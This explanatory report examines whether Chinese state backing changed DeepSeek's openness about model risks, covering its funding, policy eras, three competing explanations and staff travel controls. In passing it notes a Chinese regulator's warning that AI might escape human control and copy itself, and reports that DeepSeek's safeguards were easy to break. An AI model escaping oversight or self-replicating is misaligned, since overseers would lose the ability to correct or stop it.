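# DeepSeek's safety practice since the Chinese state embraced it

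## DeepSeek's rise and the meaning of "national champion"

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China, that develops large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Liang Wenfeng, a hedge fund manager, founded it in July 2023. Few people outside the field had heard of it before January 2025, when its R1 model matched a leading American system and set off a worldwide fall in technology shares. Within a month of the release, Liang had attended meetings with China's premier and with its president, and by the autumn of 2026 state-owned companies had put billions of yuan into the firm. It is hard to establish whether this embrace changed how openly DeepSeek discusses the risks of its models, and whether people inside the company can raise concerns about them. DeepSeek said little publicly even before the state embraced it, and much of what outsiders know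 about its internal affairs comes from anonymous sources.

### Origins and the release of R1

DeepSeek's money came from quantitative trading, which means buying and selling based on the output of statistical models. According to Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, Liang studied software engineering and AI at Zhejiang University and began quantitative trading in 2008. In 2015 he set up the fund High-Flyer, which at one point managed more than 100 billion yuan. High-Flyer introduced AI-driven strategies in 2016 and was using them for all its investing by 2017, so DeepSeek grew out of a firm that already relied on machine learning.

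DeepSeek took no outside capital for almost three years. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) describes the round that closed in June 2026 as the company's first external fundraising. *The State Investor*, a blog post by thesythesis.ai and a weaker source, adds that High-Flyer's profits had paid for everything until then and that Liang had resisted a proposal from the internet company Tencent to take a fifth of the business.

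On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that generates many intermediate steps before it answers, which improves results in mathematics, programming and similar work. Its performance was close to that of o1, the reasoning model whose full version OpenAI had released only weeks earlier. According to *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, then suffered the largest single-day loss of any company in US stock market history. Investors feared that good models might need far fewer chips than they had assumed. DeepSeek had earlier disclosed a training cost of about $5.5 million, though Geopolitechs cautioned at the time that this was only a small part of what such research costs.

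R1 was also free. DeepSeek published it with open weights, so anyone could download the parameters that determine the model's output, run the model on their own machines and modify it. The licence allowed redistribution and commercial use, both of which the licence for V3, released a month earlier, had restricted. Meinhardt and colleagues think this explains much of the uptake. R1 and V3 were free, cheap to run and good enough, though users did not regard them as the best models for every purpose.

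DeepSeek also runs the same models on its own computers as a hosted service, which people use through its app or programming interface. Hosting lets DeepSeek watch for misuse, cut off accounts, and add guardrails, which are filters that check what users send and what the model returns. These controls don't apply to downloaded weights. Someone who downloads R1 gets whatever restraint its training gave it, and can train some of that away.

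### The two meetings

On the day DeepSeek released R1, Liang attended a symposium with Premier Li Qiang at Zhongnanhai, the leadership compound in Beijing. Li was collecting comments on the government work report, according to Xinhua's *Li chairs symposium to hear suggestions on draft govt work report* (2025). The report is a yearly statement of policy and, as ChinaTalk's *Deepseek Meets Li Qiang, Data Labeling Subsidies, Taiwan's Debt, Automation Optimism* explains, comes out at the legislature's session in March. The other guests included bankers, two robotics experts, a deputy director of the National Library and a champion gymnast. Liang was the only one from a language-model company. State television's text, which Geopolitechs translated, lists him among nine speakers but gives only a collective summary of their remarks.

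It is tempting to read the invitation as a reward for R1, and the dates do not allow it. Officials must have drawn up the guest list before the model was public and a week before the market fell, so they had noticed DeepSeek for its earlier work, or Liang for his standing in finance. (An article in Lawfare moves the meeting to early 2024, which is a mistake.)

The meeting with Xi Jinping came four weeks later, on Monday 17 February 2025, according to Xinhua's *Xi attends symposium on private enterprises, delivers speech* (2025). Articles published on the 18th, such as Gordon's *Not just Alibaba’s Jack Ma* (2025), describe the same event. Wang Huning, who heads the national political advisory body, presided, and Li Qiang and Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier, attended. Dozens of private entrepreneurs were there, and six of them spoke, from Huawei, the carmaker BYD, the agricultural group New Hope,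 Will Semiconductor, the robot maker Unitree and the phone maker Xiaomi.

Liang was not one of the six. The state broadcaster CGTN (2025) identified him in footage of the audience, and Geopolitechs' *China's President Xi Meets With Chinese Tech Business Leaders* places him in the front row with Jack Ma of Alibaba, Pony Ma of Tencent and the founder of the battery maker CATL. Nothing more is on record about DeepSeek's part. RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, reads the event as an effort to get private firms investing again and to show them leading in fields such as chips, AI and robotics, which would make DeepSeek one good example among many.

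### Praise and adoption

State media took up the company quickly. Global Times' *DeepSeek shakes West’s dominance over AI devt, triggering explosion of large models* (2025) reported the views of Qi Xiangdong, chairman of the security firm Qi An Xin and a member of the political advisory body, who had been in the front row on 17 February. Qi credited DeepSeek with shaking Western dominance of AI. He then made two claims that are slightly in tension: that DeepSeek's success came from entrepreneurs and not from the authorities, and that such "grassroots" efforts would struggle to thrive without the country's support.

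Qi also complained that most government bodies and companies were "rather casual" in how they deployed large models, and he thought the risks to networks and data were beyond imagination. He sells security products, so the warning suited his business, but its publication shows that a state newspaper in February 2025 would print worries about AI deployment in the same article as praise for DeepSeek.

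In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, a Carnegie Endowment study, Singer and Sheehan (2025) found that local governments and state-owned enterprises were rushing to build DeepSeek's models into their work, many of them despite heavy debts. Officials used the models to help search for missing people, and doctors used them to help draw up treatment plans. Singer and Sheehan attribute the rush partly to politics, since provincial authorities wanted to attract investment and look competent in carrying out Beijing's priorities. They also think R1 restored the leadership's confidence that China had largely closed the gap in generative AI that ChatGPT had exposed in 2022.

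This was an unusual kind of state support. Unlike a ministry buying cars from BYD, a city government can download DeepSeek's open weights and run them on its own servers without paying the company or even telling it.

### How well the label fits

A national champion is a company, often private, that a government treats as a means of achieving national goals and protects or directs accordingly. Huawei is the usual Chinese example. Gordon, writing the day after the Xi meeting, classed Huawei and BYD as national champions and DeepSeek as one of the "up-and-comers".

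Others use the term more readily. Li (2026), in *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise*, calls DeepSeek "China's AI champion". Lawfare's article treats it as a champion of China's technological ambitions because of the Li Qiang meeting. Stefanie Kam, in a February 2026 commentary for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, applies "national champions" to China's AI start-ups as a group, but focuses on chipmakers and robot firms and mentions DeepSeek only in passing. Fortune (2026) lists the chip designer Moore Threads and two of DeepSeek's rivals, Moonshot AI and StepFun, among the companies that the government has "identified as national champions". These are all outside observers. CGTN's report on the Xi meeting used the phrase "latest rising AI star" for DeepSeek, which does not commit the state to anything.

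DeepSeek clearly had some features of a national champion. It had access to the top leadership, and public bodies adopted its models. It was also somewhat protected. The Information, which wrote of "a status akin to national treasure", reported that the company had restricted foreign travel for some researchers and that the provincial government had begun screening investors.

DeepSeek does not have the state's exclusive favour. A year after Liang's visit, the head of another AI company, MiniMax, attended the premier's symposium, becoming the second guest from the industry, after Liang, according to Yicai Global's *MiniMax CEO, Eight Others Speak on China's 15th Five-Year Plan at Symposium*. Liang also doesn't talk like the head of a state project, at least in private. According to one of Jiang's unnamed sources, Liang told investors in May 2026 that DeepSeek cared only about making its models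 more intelligent.

For most of DeepSeek's history, its funding was the aspect that least fit the "national champion" label, and it is also the aspect that has changed most. DeepSeek began without state funding. Before the first outside round, in June 2026, many expected a state fund to lead. Liang led it himself with about 20 billion yuan out of some 51 billion, and the national AI fund put in a little under 1 billion. That fund was the only outside investor that did not have to invest through a partnership Liang manages and give up its vote, according to 郑 (2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*, a report in the Hangzhou press.

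The second round, in October 2026, raised 105.5 billion yuan, twice as much as the first, and valued the company at about 615 billion yuan (some $92 billion). State investors supplied around 27 percent of it, compared with 2 percent of the first, according to 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), which summarizes The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. The state investors included China Mobile, China Telecom, China Life and CITIC Securities. The sums come from leaks, but the investors' names are better supported. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) found many of them in company registration records, which also show that the vehicle for the second round holds 17.3 percent of DeepSeek. If state investors own 27 percent of that vehicle, they indirectly hold a little under 5 percent of the company through this round.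 郑 reports that this stake carries no votes.

A five percent stake without a vote falls far short of state control, but the state may have influence through means other than shareholding. In May 2026, China Daily quoted a researcher who said that state-backed investors increasingly bring computing power and data as well as capital, and who pointed to DeepSeek's reported move to Huawei's AI chips. These resources may matter more than cash to a company that cannot freely buy American chips.

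DeepSeek has had the prestige of a national champion since early 2025, but the funding of one only since the second half of 2026. Claims about how "state backing" affected its conduct need to specify which of the two they mean, because shareholders who arrived in the second half of 2026 cannot have caused a change in the company's behaviour in mid-2025.

### The models

The dates below come from the running list of releases that DeepSeek (2025) set beside its announcement of V3.2 and has kept up since.

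- **26 December 2024:** V3, the general-purpose model that preceded R1.
- **20 January 2025:** R1. A revised version, R1-0528, followed on 28 May.
- **21 August 2025:** V3.1.
- **1 December 2025:** V3.2, which DeepSeek presented as a reasoning model for agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps. An experimental version had come out on 29 September.
- **24 April 2026:** V4, as a preview.
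- **13 August 2026:** V4-Pro in its general release, also written V4-Pro-0813. State media now treated even an upgrade as news, as in 宋 (2026), in *China's DeepSeek upgrades its V4 Pro model*, for China Daily.
- **10 September 2026:** V4.1-Flash, a model of 552 billion parameters that also handles images.
- **17 October 2026:** V4.1-Flash-1017, a revision of the September model.

China Economic Review's *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model* (2026) reports that DeepSeek claimed better results for V4.1-Flash than for its Chinese rivals on several tests, including CyberGym, which measures how well a model can reproduce known security flaws in real software. A high score is a selling point for programmers and also evidence of an ability that an attacker could use.

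### Content control and systemic risk

"Safety" has two meanings in discussions of Chinese AI, and a model can easily be safe in one sense but not the other. One meaning is content control, the duty of AI services in China to keep their output within political and legal limits. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, enforces this duty. Singer and Sheehan describe audits in which the regulator's specialists focus on whether a model responds acceptably to politically sensitive questions. They note that until about 2023, "AI safety" in China mostly meant content control.

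Systemic risk is large-scale harm from a highly capable model. DeepSeek's December 2026 risk policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model. The policy sets conditions on future releases, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).

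Suppose a model politely changes the subject when asked what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989, but provides working code when asked how to break into a hospital's network. It would do well in an audit of political answers and fail a test for cyber risk. The example is invented, but the combination is a familiar complaint. DW quotes a warning about "security shortcomings and censorship" in popular Chinese models like DeepSeek's. We can therefore infer very little about a model's cyber risk from its developer's compliance with political censorship rules.

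To learn about the second, outsiders usually start with the model card, a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe it and its shortcomings. Fuller cards report safety tests, including what the testers tried and how often the model gave dangerous help. A thin card may list little beyond benchmark scores and instructions for running the model. The difference matters more for open-weight models, because the people who download them have to supply any guardrails themselves.

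## Three explanations of what state backing does to a lab's safety practice

People who study Chinese AI give three accounts of what happens to a lab's openness about risk once the state takes an interest in it. On the secrecy view, the lab goes quiet. On the duty view, officials expect more of the lab, including on safety. On the ordinary-lab view, the state matters less than the lab's size, the strength of its models and the industry's habits. Hardly anyone holds only one of these views. Singer and Sheehan's Carnegie study, for example, contains material for both the secrecy and duty views.

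### The secrecy view

The argument starts from the premise that once officials regard a technology as strategic, they want to guard what its researchers know. In March 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had begun warning leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers against travel to the United States. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns*, officials feared that experts might leak sensitive information, that American companies might acquire valuable technology, and that foreign authorities might detain executives as diplomatic leverage.

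A serious risk evaluation contains the sort of detail that worries such officials, although none of these fears is about safety tests. To show that a model can help with a cyberattack, testers have to describe what it can do, how they got it to do so and which safeguards failed. Singer and Sheehan mention reports that some DeepSeek staff had access to information that could count as state secrets. An employee in that position can't easily tell which parts of an evaluation are safe to publish, so the cautious choice is to publish none of it.

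Prestige gives a company a second reason to keep quiet about risks. When a government has held up a company as proof that the country has caught up, a finding that its models are dangerous embarrasses the government as well as the company's managers. Singer and Sheehan think Chinese developers used to have fairly wide latitude to set their own policies on frontier safety (the safety of the most capable models), and may now hesitate to depart from norms that the party apparatus implies but doesn't spell out. If managers can't predict how officials would react to a frank risk report, such norms can deter them from publishing one even when nobody has forbidden it.

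The third reason is commercial. In September 2025 the South China Morning Post reported that DeepSeek had evaluated the serious risks of its models without publishing the results. Chang and Hsiao, in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, report experts' explanation that Beijing watches AI for threats, so firms keep their findings private to avoid eroding market confidence. Sarah Sun, executive director of AI Governance Exchange, a non-profit in Singapore, said that OpenAI and Anthropic regularly publish risk assessments, partly to support their fundraising. Chinese firms avoid doing so, Sun said, because a model with a reputation for risk has trouble winning acceptance from regulators and investors.

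Sun argues that the same document has different consequences in the two countries. An American investor who reads that a model came close to helping with a biological weapon may conclude that the model is powerful and its developer careful, while a Chinese official may conclude that the service threatens social stability. A city government may then buy from another company. tech360.tv, which drew on the same reporting, also cites experts who found Chinese companies less outspoken about risk than American ones, even though their models were only months behind.

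The contrast oversimplifies the American side. Fundraising may explain why some American firms talk about risk, but it doesn't lead all of them to do so. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a comparison of what 13 developers disclose, supports the idea that companies publish evaluations to make their products look capable. But only four of the 13 tested for risks before release and reported the results: AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. Google, Meta and xAI were not among them, though they also want customers and investors.

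The secrecy view also concerns whom a lab tells. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* cites Zhang Linghan, a professor at China University of Political Science and Law who heads an AI governance institute there, on China's rules for the most advanced models. Zhang said the rules do not require regular red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to bring out harmful behaviour. They depend mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and "timely reporting to the government". A lab can fully meet the reporting expectation without telling the public anything.

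Nathan Labenz, an American podcaster who spent two weeks among Chinese researchers and company leaders in July 2026, offers a similar explanation in The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*. He guesses that companies regard setting safety standards as the government's job, so a firm that published its own might seem to overstep. He does not name any of the people he spoke to.

Some evidence from software security counts against the secrecy view. Chinese rules restrict what vendors may disclose about security flaws in their products, so the government could use the law to hide bad news. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) examines whether it did so after the launch of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding such flaws with AI. The paper found neither of the changes a clampdown should have caused: a drop in the number of flaws that Chinese vendors published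 themselves, and a rise in the share published by independent bodies, which don't need the vendors' cooperation. One independent issuer, VulDB, listed only 18 flaws in Chinese products in July 2026, down from 172 in April, but publication by independent bodies recovered in August. Flaws in office software matter little to national prestige, so this is better evidence of the state's general habits than of its treatment of a favoured AI lab.

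Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, runs a public website in Chinese and English that scores models for safety and places many Chinese ones below the leading American ones. Labenz saw no sign that this had got Concordia into trouble. Unflattering findings about Chinese models can therefore appear in China, at least when someone other than the developer publishes them.

### The duty view

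The duty view rests on a pattern that Singer and Sheehan trace through four eras of Chinese AI policy since 2017. Leaders loosen the rules and treat technology as a source of growth when they think the country is behind, then reassert control when they feel strong.

- **2017 to early 2020:** Beijing published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, poured in money and regulated little.
- **2020 to late 2022:** Chinese firms led in facial recognition and the economy grew by 8.4 percent in 2021. Regulators felt able to be strict. They halted the stock-market listing of Ant Group, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion, and wrote rules for recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.
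- **Late 2022 to early 2025:** ChatGPT showed that China had fallen behind just as growth slumped. In April 2023 the internet regulator drafted a rule demanding "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" in all training data and outputs, which no developer could have met. Scholars and companies objected, and the version of July 2023 was much milder.
- **Early 2025 onwards:** Confidence returned with R1, but the economy stayed weak. Venture capital investment in Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half in the first quarter of 2025 compared with a year earlier.

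In the earlier eras, confidence and growth rose or fell together, so Beijing's next move was fairly easy to guess. Since R1 they have pointed in opposite directions, and Singer and Sheehan decline to predict which will matter more to Beijing. If confidence does, a national champion will face more demands, because its success made the leaders confident, and confident leaders ask more of companies, starting with the most visible.

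This supports only part of the duty view, because in the past "control" meant control of content. The view also requires Beijing's idea of a dangerous model to have widened to include systemic risk, and its holders can cite considerable evidence that it has. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi Jinping warned of unprecedented risks, and the official summary called for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) records that one of the country's seven top officials had warned at Davos that winter against unrestrained AI competition, and that AI safety had entered high-level plans for public emergencies. Chang and Hsiao report that the internet regulator updated its AI safety framework later in 2025 to warn that AI might escape human control and seek outside resources to copy itself.

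Xi returned to the subject in July 2026, when he called for faster progress on safeguards against loss of control in the opening speech of the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Labenz thought the cynical reading, that "loss of control" means loss of social control, was incomplete. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society called Xi's remarks groundbreaking in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026).

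#### The China AI Safety and Development Association

The duty view's other mechanism is foreign policy. In February 2025, on the sidelines of an AI summit in Paris, a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). They presented it as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) gives the fullest account of CnAISDA, based on dozens of interviews.

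CnAISDA is a network of existing organisations centred on Tsinghua University. Its members include the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and research groups under the industry ministry. Some of the people behind it have warned about catastrophic risk for years. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, told a Shanghai audience in 2024 that humans would be "eliminated" if they did nothing about AI. Xue Lan advises the State Council, China's cabinet, and Fu Ying is a former vice-minister of foreign affairs. A launch document calls for early-warning thresholds for AI systems that could pose catastrophic or existential risks.

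The association did very little within China, at least in its first months. As of June 2025 it tested no models, imposed no requirements on developers, and had no visible staff or budget of its own. Its website was only in English. Its name puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese. Singer and colleagues suspect that the government backed the association mainly to get a seat in international discussions.

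Such a body could lead to duties for a lab in Hangzhou because a government that tells foreigners it takes catastrophic risk seriously needs something to show them, and they will ask about its most famous lab. The experts who speak for China abroad also advise officials at home, where the association gives them more standing. International ideas have already reached Chinese labs this way. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI developers promised to publish safety frameworks with risk thresholds that would trigger action. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at the time. An industry alliance guided by China's industry ministry then wrote a domestic set of commitments, which 17 Chinese companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. Singer and colleagues add a more selfish motive. Now that Chinese models are near the frontier, a dangerous system could appear first in a Chinese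 lab, behind the country's own firewall.

#### From commitments to rules

Promises are easy to make, and the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments never published the frameworks they promised, as Labenz complains. The duty view is more convincing where the state has issued rules. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* describes an article on AI that China added to its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025. The article commits the state to better risk monitoring, evaluation and oversight, but it is in a chapter on what the state will do and reads more like a statement of intent than a demand on developers. The ethics measures of April 2026 are stricter. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that the industry ministry and nine other bodies now require universities, research institutes and companies to set up AI ethics committees,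 which must review projects before they start. Certain high-risk projects also need a further round of review by experts.

The state could impose more safety requirements. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes how the government could extend its rules on generative AI to require tests for dangerous capabilities, with stronger safeguards at higher levels of risk. These requirements would be part of the system it uses to prepare for other emergencies. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance and contributed to the Asia Society collection, expects Beijing to keep exploring risk tiers, testing before release, disclosure and monitoring after release. Beijing has held the industry back before. Labenz recalls that Chinese companies with chatbots ready to launch had to wait about six months in 2023 while officials wrote the standards.

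The state lacks a body with both the expertise to check the most capable models and the authority to require such checks. Triolo considers the Shanghai AI Laboratory perhaps the country's most capable evaluator, but finds little public evidence that it can demand access to another developer's model before release. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes agencies that have authority but lack the specialists to evaluate frontier models. Without such a body, officials would have to rely largely on what labs choose to tell them.

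It is also unclear whether regulators want to ask. Alvin Wang Graylin went to the same Shanghai conference as Triolo and came back with a different impression. Contacts close to the regulators told Graylin that "safety" in practice still meant security and control of information, and the labs treated it as compliance. Loss of control was largely absent from their priorities. The two accounts may both be accurate, since Triolo focuses on the safety institutes and Graylin on regulators and developers. If so, the concern that Triolo noticed had not yet reached the people who train the models. The China Media Project found DeepSeek's safeguards easy to break and asked why a country so fixated on regulating AI trailed on such a basic matter. If Graylin is right, part of the answer is that the regulation had mostly been about security and control of information.

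The direction is particularly uncertain for open weights. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* argues that the government is committed to both development and security, knows that they can clash, and has not decided how to balance them.

### The ordinary-lab view

On the ordinary-lab view, DeepSeek would have published much the same things about risk if it had developed in Paris or Toronto, with the same small research team and the same habit of giving its models away.

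One reason is that a full safety evaluation takes researchers and computing power that a small lab would rather spend on its next model. Several of the Chinese developers and officials Graylin met argued that American chip restrictions make this worse, since a lab short of chips will skimp on testing. The trade-off is real, though they have an obvious interest in saying so. Labenz found that established companies such as Alibaba, Ant Group and Tencent seemed more inclined to do safety work than start-ups racing to catch up. Concordia AI had reviewed ten major Chinese companies and found that five had recently published a safety evaluation alongside a model, though not with every release. Labenz's explanations for the difference between established companies and start-ups include money and a more mature company culture, but also a wish to stay in the government's favor, so the ordinary-lab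 view doesn't fully explain the pattern.

The strength of a lab's models also affects its safety practice. Labenz compares the Chinese start-ups to Meta at the time of Llama 2 and Llama 3. A developer a year behind the frontier can reason that stronger systems have been on the market for that long without a disaster, so its own release adds little danger. This reasoning weakens as the gap closes, so a lab that catches up should start to test and disclose more, whatever its government wants.

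Open weights, which many people attribute to state policy, also have a commercial explanation. Chinese customers pay little for text models, so the labs look for demand abroad, and free weights help them find it. Lab leaders told Graylin that nobody in government had pressed them to close their models, and they described Alibaba's more closed approach to some models as a business decision. Reuters and the Financial Times reported that same month that Beijing was considering limits on exporting advanced models, and Graylin allows that the labs may not have known. Sinocities' *The "Low trust-Open Source" Paradox of AI Adoption in China* also warns that crediting far-sighted government promotion for China's open models oversimplifies how business there works.

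Publishing weights itself affects safety practice, because a lab can't monitor downloaded copies and so has less misuse to report. Chinese regulation has a similar effect. Labenz found that officials and researchers think mainly about the service a company offers to the public, and expect whoever builds a service on downloaded weights to be responsible for it.

The ordinary-lab view also rests on professional habits. The AI writer Nathan Lambert visited several Chinese labs in the spring of 2026. According to a summary of his essay (bayesiansapien 2026, *Lambert*), concern with how models ought to behave does not influence research there to the degree it does in the West. DeepSeek was not among the labs listed. Visitors on another tour judged the internet regulator to be "hands-off, for now" (Lingua Sinica, *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*), though they got few concrete answers about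 its dealings with the labs. Labenz, by contrast, heard of contact every week and sometimes every day. Nobody outside the companies seems to know which impression is more accurate, and the ordinary-lab view depends rather heavily on the answer.

The best evidence for this explanation comes from the West, where labs under the same government behave very differently. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies' published frameworks on how openly they commit to sharing test results. The scores ran from 0 to 77 percent, with Anthropic at the top, OpenAI and Microsoft at 64 and Google DeepMind at 43. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that Meta, Mistral and xAI, which it groups as frontier followers or open-weight developers, had worked with outside assessors less consistently than the leaders. Labenz argues that without OpenAI and Anthropic, much of the reported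 safety gap between American and Chinese companies would disappear.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave three companies failing grades: xAI (United States), DeepSeek (China) and Mistral (Europe). Mistral came last, although the European Union leads in regulating AI safety. The institute concludes that the problem of inadequate safety is global rather than regional.

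These comparisons show that a lab can neglect safety without the Chinese state's involvement, but they don't rule out that the state affected a particular Chinese lab. Two companies may be equally silent about safety because one doesn't want to test and the other has tested but is afraid to publish the results.

### What each view predicts

The table compares what each view implies about what a lab discloses, how its models behave, what its staff say, and how it compares with rivals that have less official favour. These predictions go further than the claims above, because most of the people who made those claims were describing Chinese companies in general. Sun's argument, for instance, applies to any firm that answers to Chinese regulators. It becomes an argument about state backing only if we add that a favoured firm has more to lose from bad news than an obscure one.

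| | Secrecy view | Duty view | Ordinary-lab view | Real conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Public disclosure of risks** | Falls after the state's embrace, above all for dangerous abilities. Benchmark scores still appear. | Rises, in step with new rules and diplomatic events. | Follows the strength of the models, the size of the team and what competitors publish. | **Yes.** The secrecy and duty views expect opposite changes. |
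| **Behaviour of the models** | Strict on political content. Other weaknesses last longer, since the lab doesn't discuss them. | Fewer dangerous answers, first in the hosted service and later, if at all, in the open weights. | Much like models from labs of similar size and strength in other countries. | **Partly.** Weak safeguards fit both the secrecy and ordinary-lab views. |
| **Staff who speak out** | Fewer do so, and they avoid criticising the company. | They speak through ethics committees, standards bodies and official conferences. | They say as much or as little as before. The founder and the lab's culture decide. | **Partly.** Approved speech fits both the secrecy and duty views. |
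| **Rivals without the same status** | More open than the favoured lab. | Less open than the favoured lab, until the rules reach everyone. | Differ among themselves, with no pattern by status. | **Yes.** All three views disagree. |

The secrecy and duty views are partly compatible, because a lab could report more to officials while telling the public less. Zhang's description of frontier regulation would allow this. A lab that publishes nothing may still be fulfilling a duty to report privately, which outsiders can hardly test. The evidence can support or weaken only the version of the duty view in which labs report publicly. If a lab published a frank account of its own model's dangerous abilities, with the state's evident approval, that would be hard to reconcile with the secrecy view.

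Silence is harder to interpret, because a lab that said little about risk before it had state backing can't become much quieter afterwards. Even if the backing made it more secretive, its publications might barely change. A new safety policy is ambiguous too, since a lab might write one because officials asked for it or because its models had become strong enough to worry its own researchers. To distinguish between these explanations, we need to know the order of events and have some idea of what other labs were doing at the time.

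Comparing DeepSeek with its rivals should be the most informative test, because each of the three explanations implies a different result. But the comparison is difficult because Moonshot AI and StepFun, two obvious choices, are also on Fortune's list of national champions, and every Chinese lab answers to the same internet regulator. If all the labs were equally quiet about safety, that would be evidence against state favour having a special effect, but the state could still be the reason they are all quiet.

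## Controls on DeepSeek's staff, investors and technology

Officials seem to guard some of what DeepSeek's people know, as the secrecy view assumes, but nearly all the evidence comes from unnamed people who spoke to American news organisations. Neither DeepSeek nor any Chinese ministry has publicly confirmed their accounts. The evidence on ownership is firmer because it comes from China's public company register, which journalists have read closely.

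### Travel

The Wall Street Journal published the first report at the end of February 2025 (on Friday 28 February according to Taipei Times (2025), on the Saturday according to others). Citing people familiar with the matter, it reported that officials had warned people across the AI industry against travelling to the United States. GZERO Media (2025) reports that the warnings came from officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, and that there was no formal ban. Anyone who went anyway had to give a detailed account afterwards of whom they had met, according to Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Authorities Instruct AI Entrepreneurs to Avoid Visiting the US*. Officials feared that executives might become bargaining chips, for which there was a precedent in 2018, when Canada arrested Huawei's vice chairwoman, Meng Wanzhou, at Washington's request.

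About two weeks later, The Information reported that DeepSeek executives had in the preceding weeks forbidden some research and development staff to travel abroad freely, citing three people familiar with the company. Summaries of the article add that these employees had to hand in their passports, and NDTV reports that High-Flyer, Liang's hedge fund, holds them.

It is less clear who gave the order. The Information's sources attribute the ban to company executives. The Decoder says it is unconfirmed whether the restrictions came from management or the authorities, while NDTV reports that the government had tightened its rules for the company. These accounts could all be true, since managers might collect passports after hearing officials warn against foreign travel, even without a written order. The number of people affected is also unknown. DeepSeek had about 130 employees at the time,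 so even a short list would have covered a good part of its research team.

Later articles give conflicting dates for the controls. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, from May 2026, says they began at DeepSeek "earlier this year", but also places them shortly after R1's release in January 2025. AI Tool Briefing's *China Locks Down AI Talent* gives December 2025 and credits Bloomberg, whose article doesn't include that date. The Information's report was out by 15 March 2025, when DigiBanglaTech's *China's Tightened Tactics on AI* (2025) cited it. "Recent weeks" therefore means February or early March 2025, close to Liang's appearance at the Xi meeting and more than a year before DeepSeek took any money from the state.

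On 26 May 2026 Bloomberg reported stricter travel controls, this time clearly imposed by the state. ThePrint carries the article as *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026). Government agencies had told certain founders, researchers and executives at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, that they needed official approval before going abroad. Previously, some AI engineers had only had to report their plans. Beijing has long restricted travel by nuclear scientists, prominent academics and the heads of state-owned firms. The new controls extended to private companies, and officials chose people by their importance to the country, regardless of rank or employer.

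Bloomberg's sources did not say how many people were on the list or how senior they had to be. DeepSeek, Alibaba and the industry ministry did not respond to Bloomberg's questions, and Reuters could not immediately verify the story (Ghosh, 2026, *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*). Some retellings go further than the original. The Next Web says Bloomberg reported that top researchers across the industry are surrendering their passports, but the text in ThePrint mentions passports only in connection with state-owned enterprises.

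The industry had official advice from February 2025, DeepSeek had a company rule by March, and selected people needed state permission by May 2026. The advice and the permission requirement also applied to DeepSeek's competitors. As far as anyone has reported, only DeepSeek had such a company rule, and the state's responsibility is less certain for that rule than for the other two measures.

### Investors and recruiters

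The Information reported in the same article, citing two other people, that the Zhejiang government had begun screening potential investors before they could meet DeepSeek's leaders in person. NDTV went further, saying that the government now plays a direct role in deciding who can invest. Officials who screen visitors can stop a suspicious fund from meeting the leaders without having any say over who owns shares. Neither the screening criteria nor the name of any rejected investor is public. The screening also had little effect on DeepSeek at the time, since it was not raising money.

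Zhejiang also reportedly told headhunters to stop recruiting from DeepSeek, but this is weak evidence because it appears in Noqta, a minor website, with no indication of who first reported it. There is better evidence that DeepSeek itself acts to prevent poaching. GMT Eight's *China's DeepSeek Imposes Anti-Poaching Condition in First External Fundraise* (2026) describes a condition that Liang set out in a four-hour online meeting in May 2026, which required investors to promise not to hire DeepSeek's employees or encourage them to found competitors. That report is also second-hand, from a media platform affiliated with the business publisher 36Kr, but the motive is an ordinary commercial one. A company that demands such a promise from its own investors might well have locked up employees' passports without being asked to by the government.

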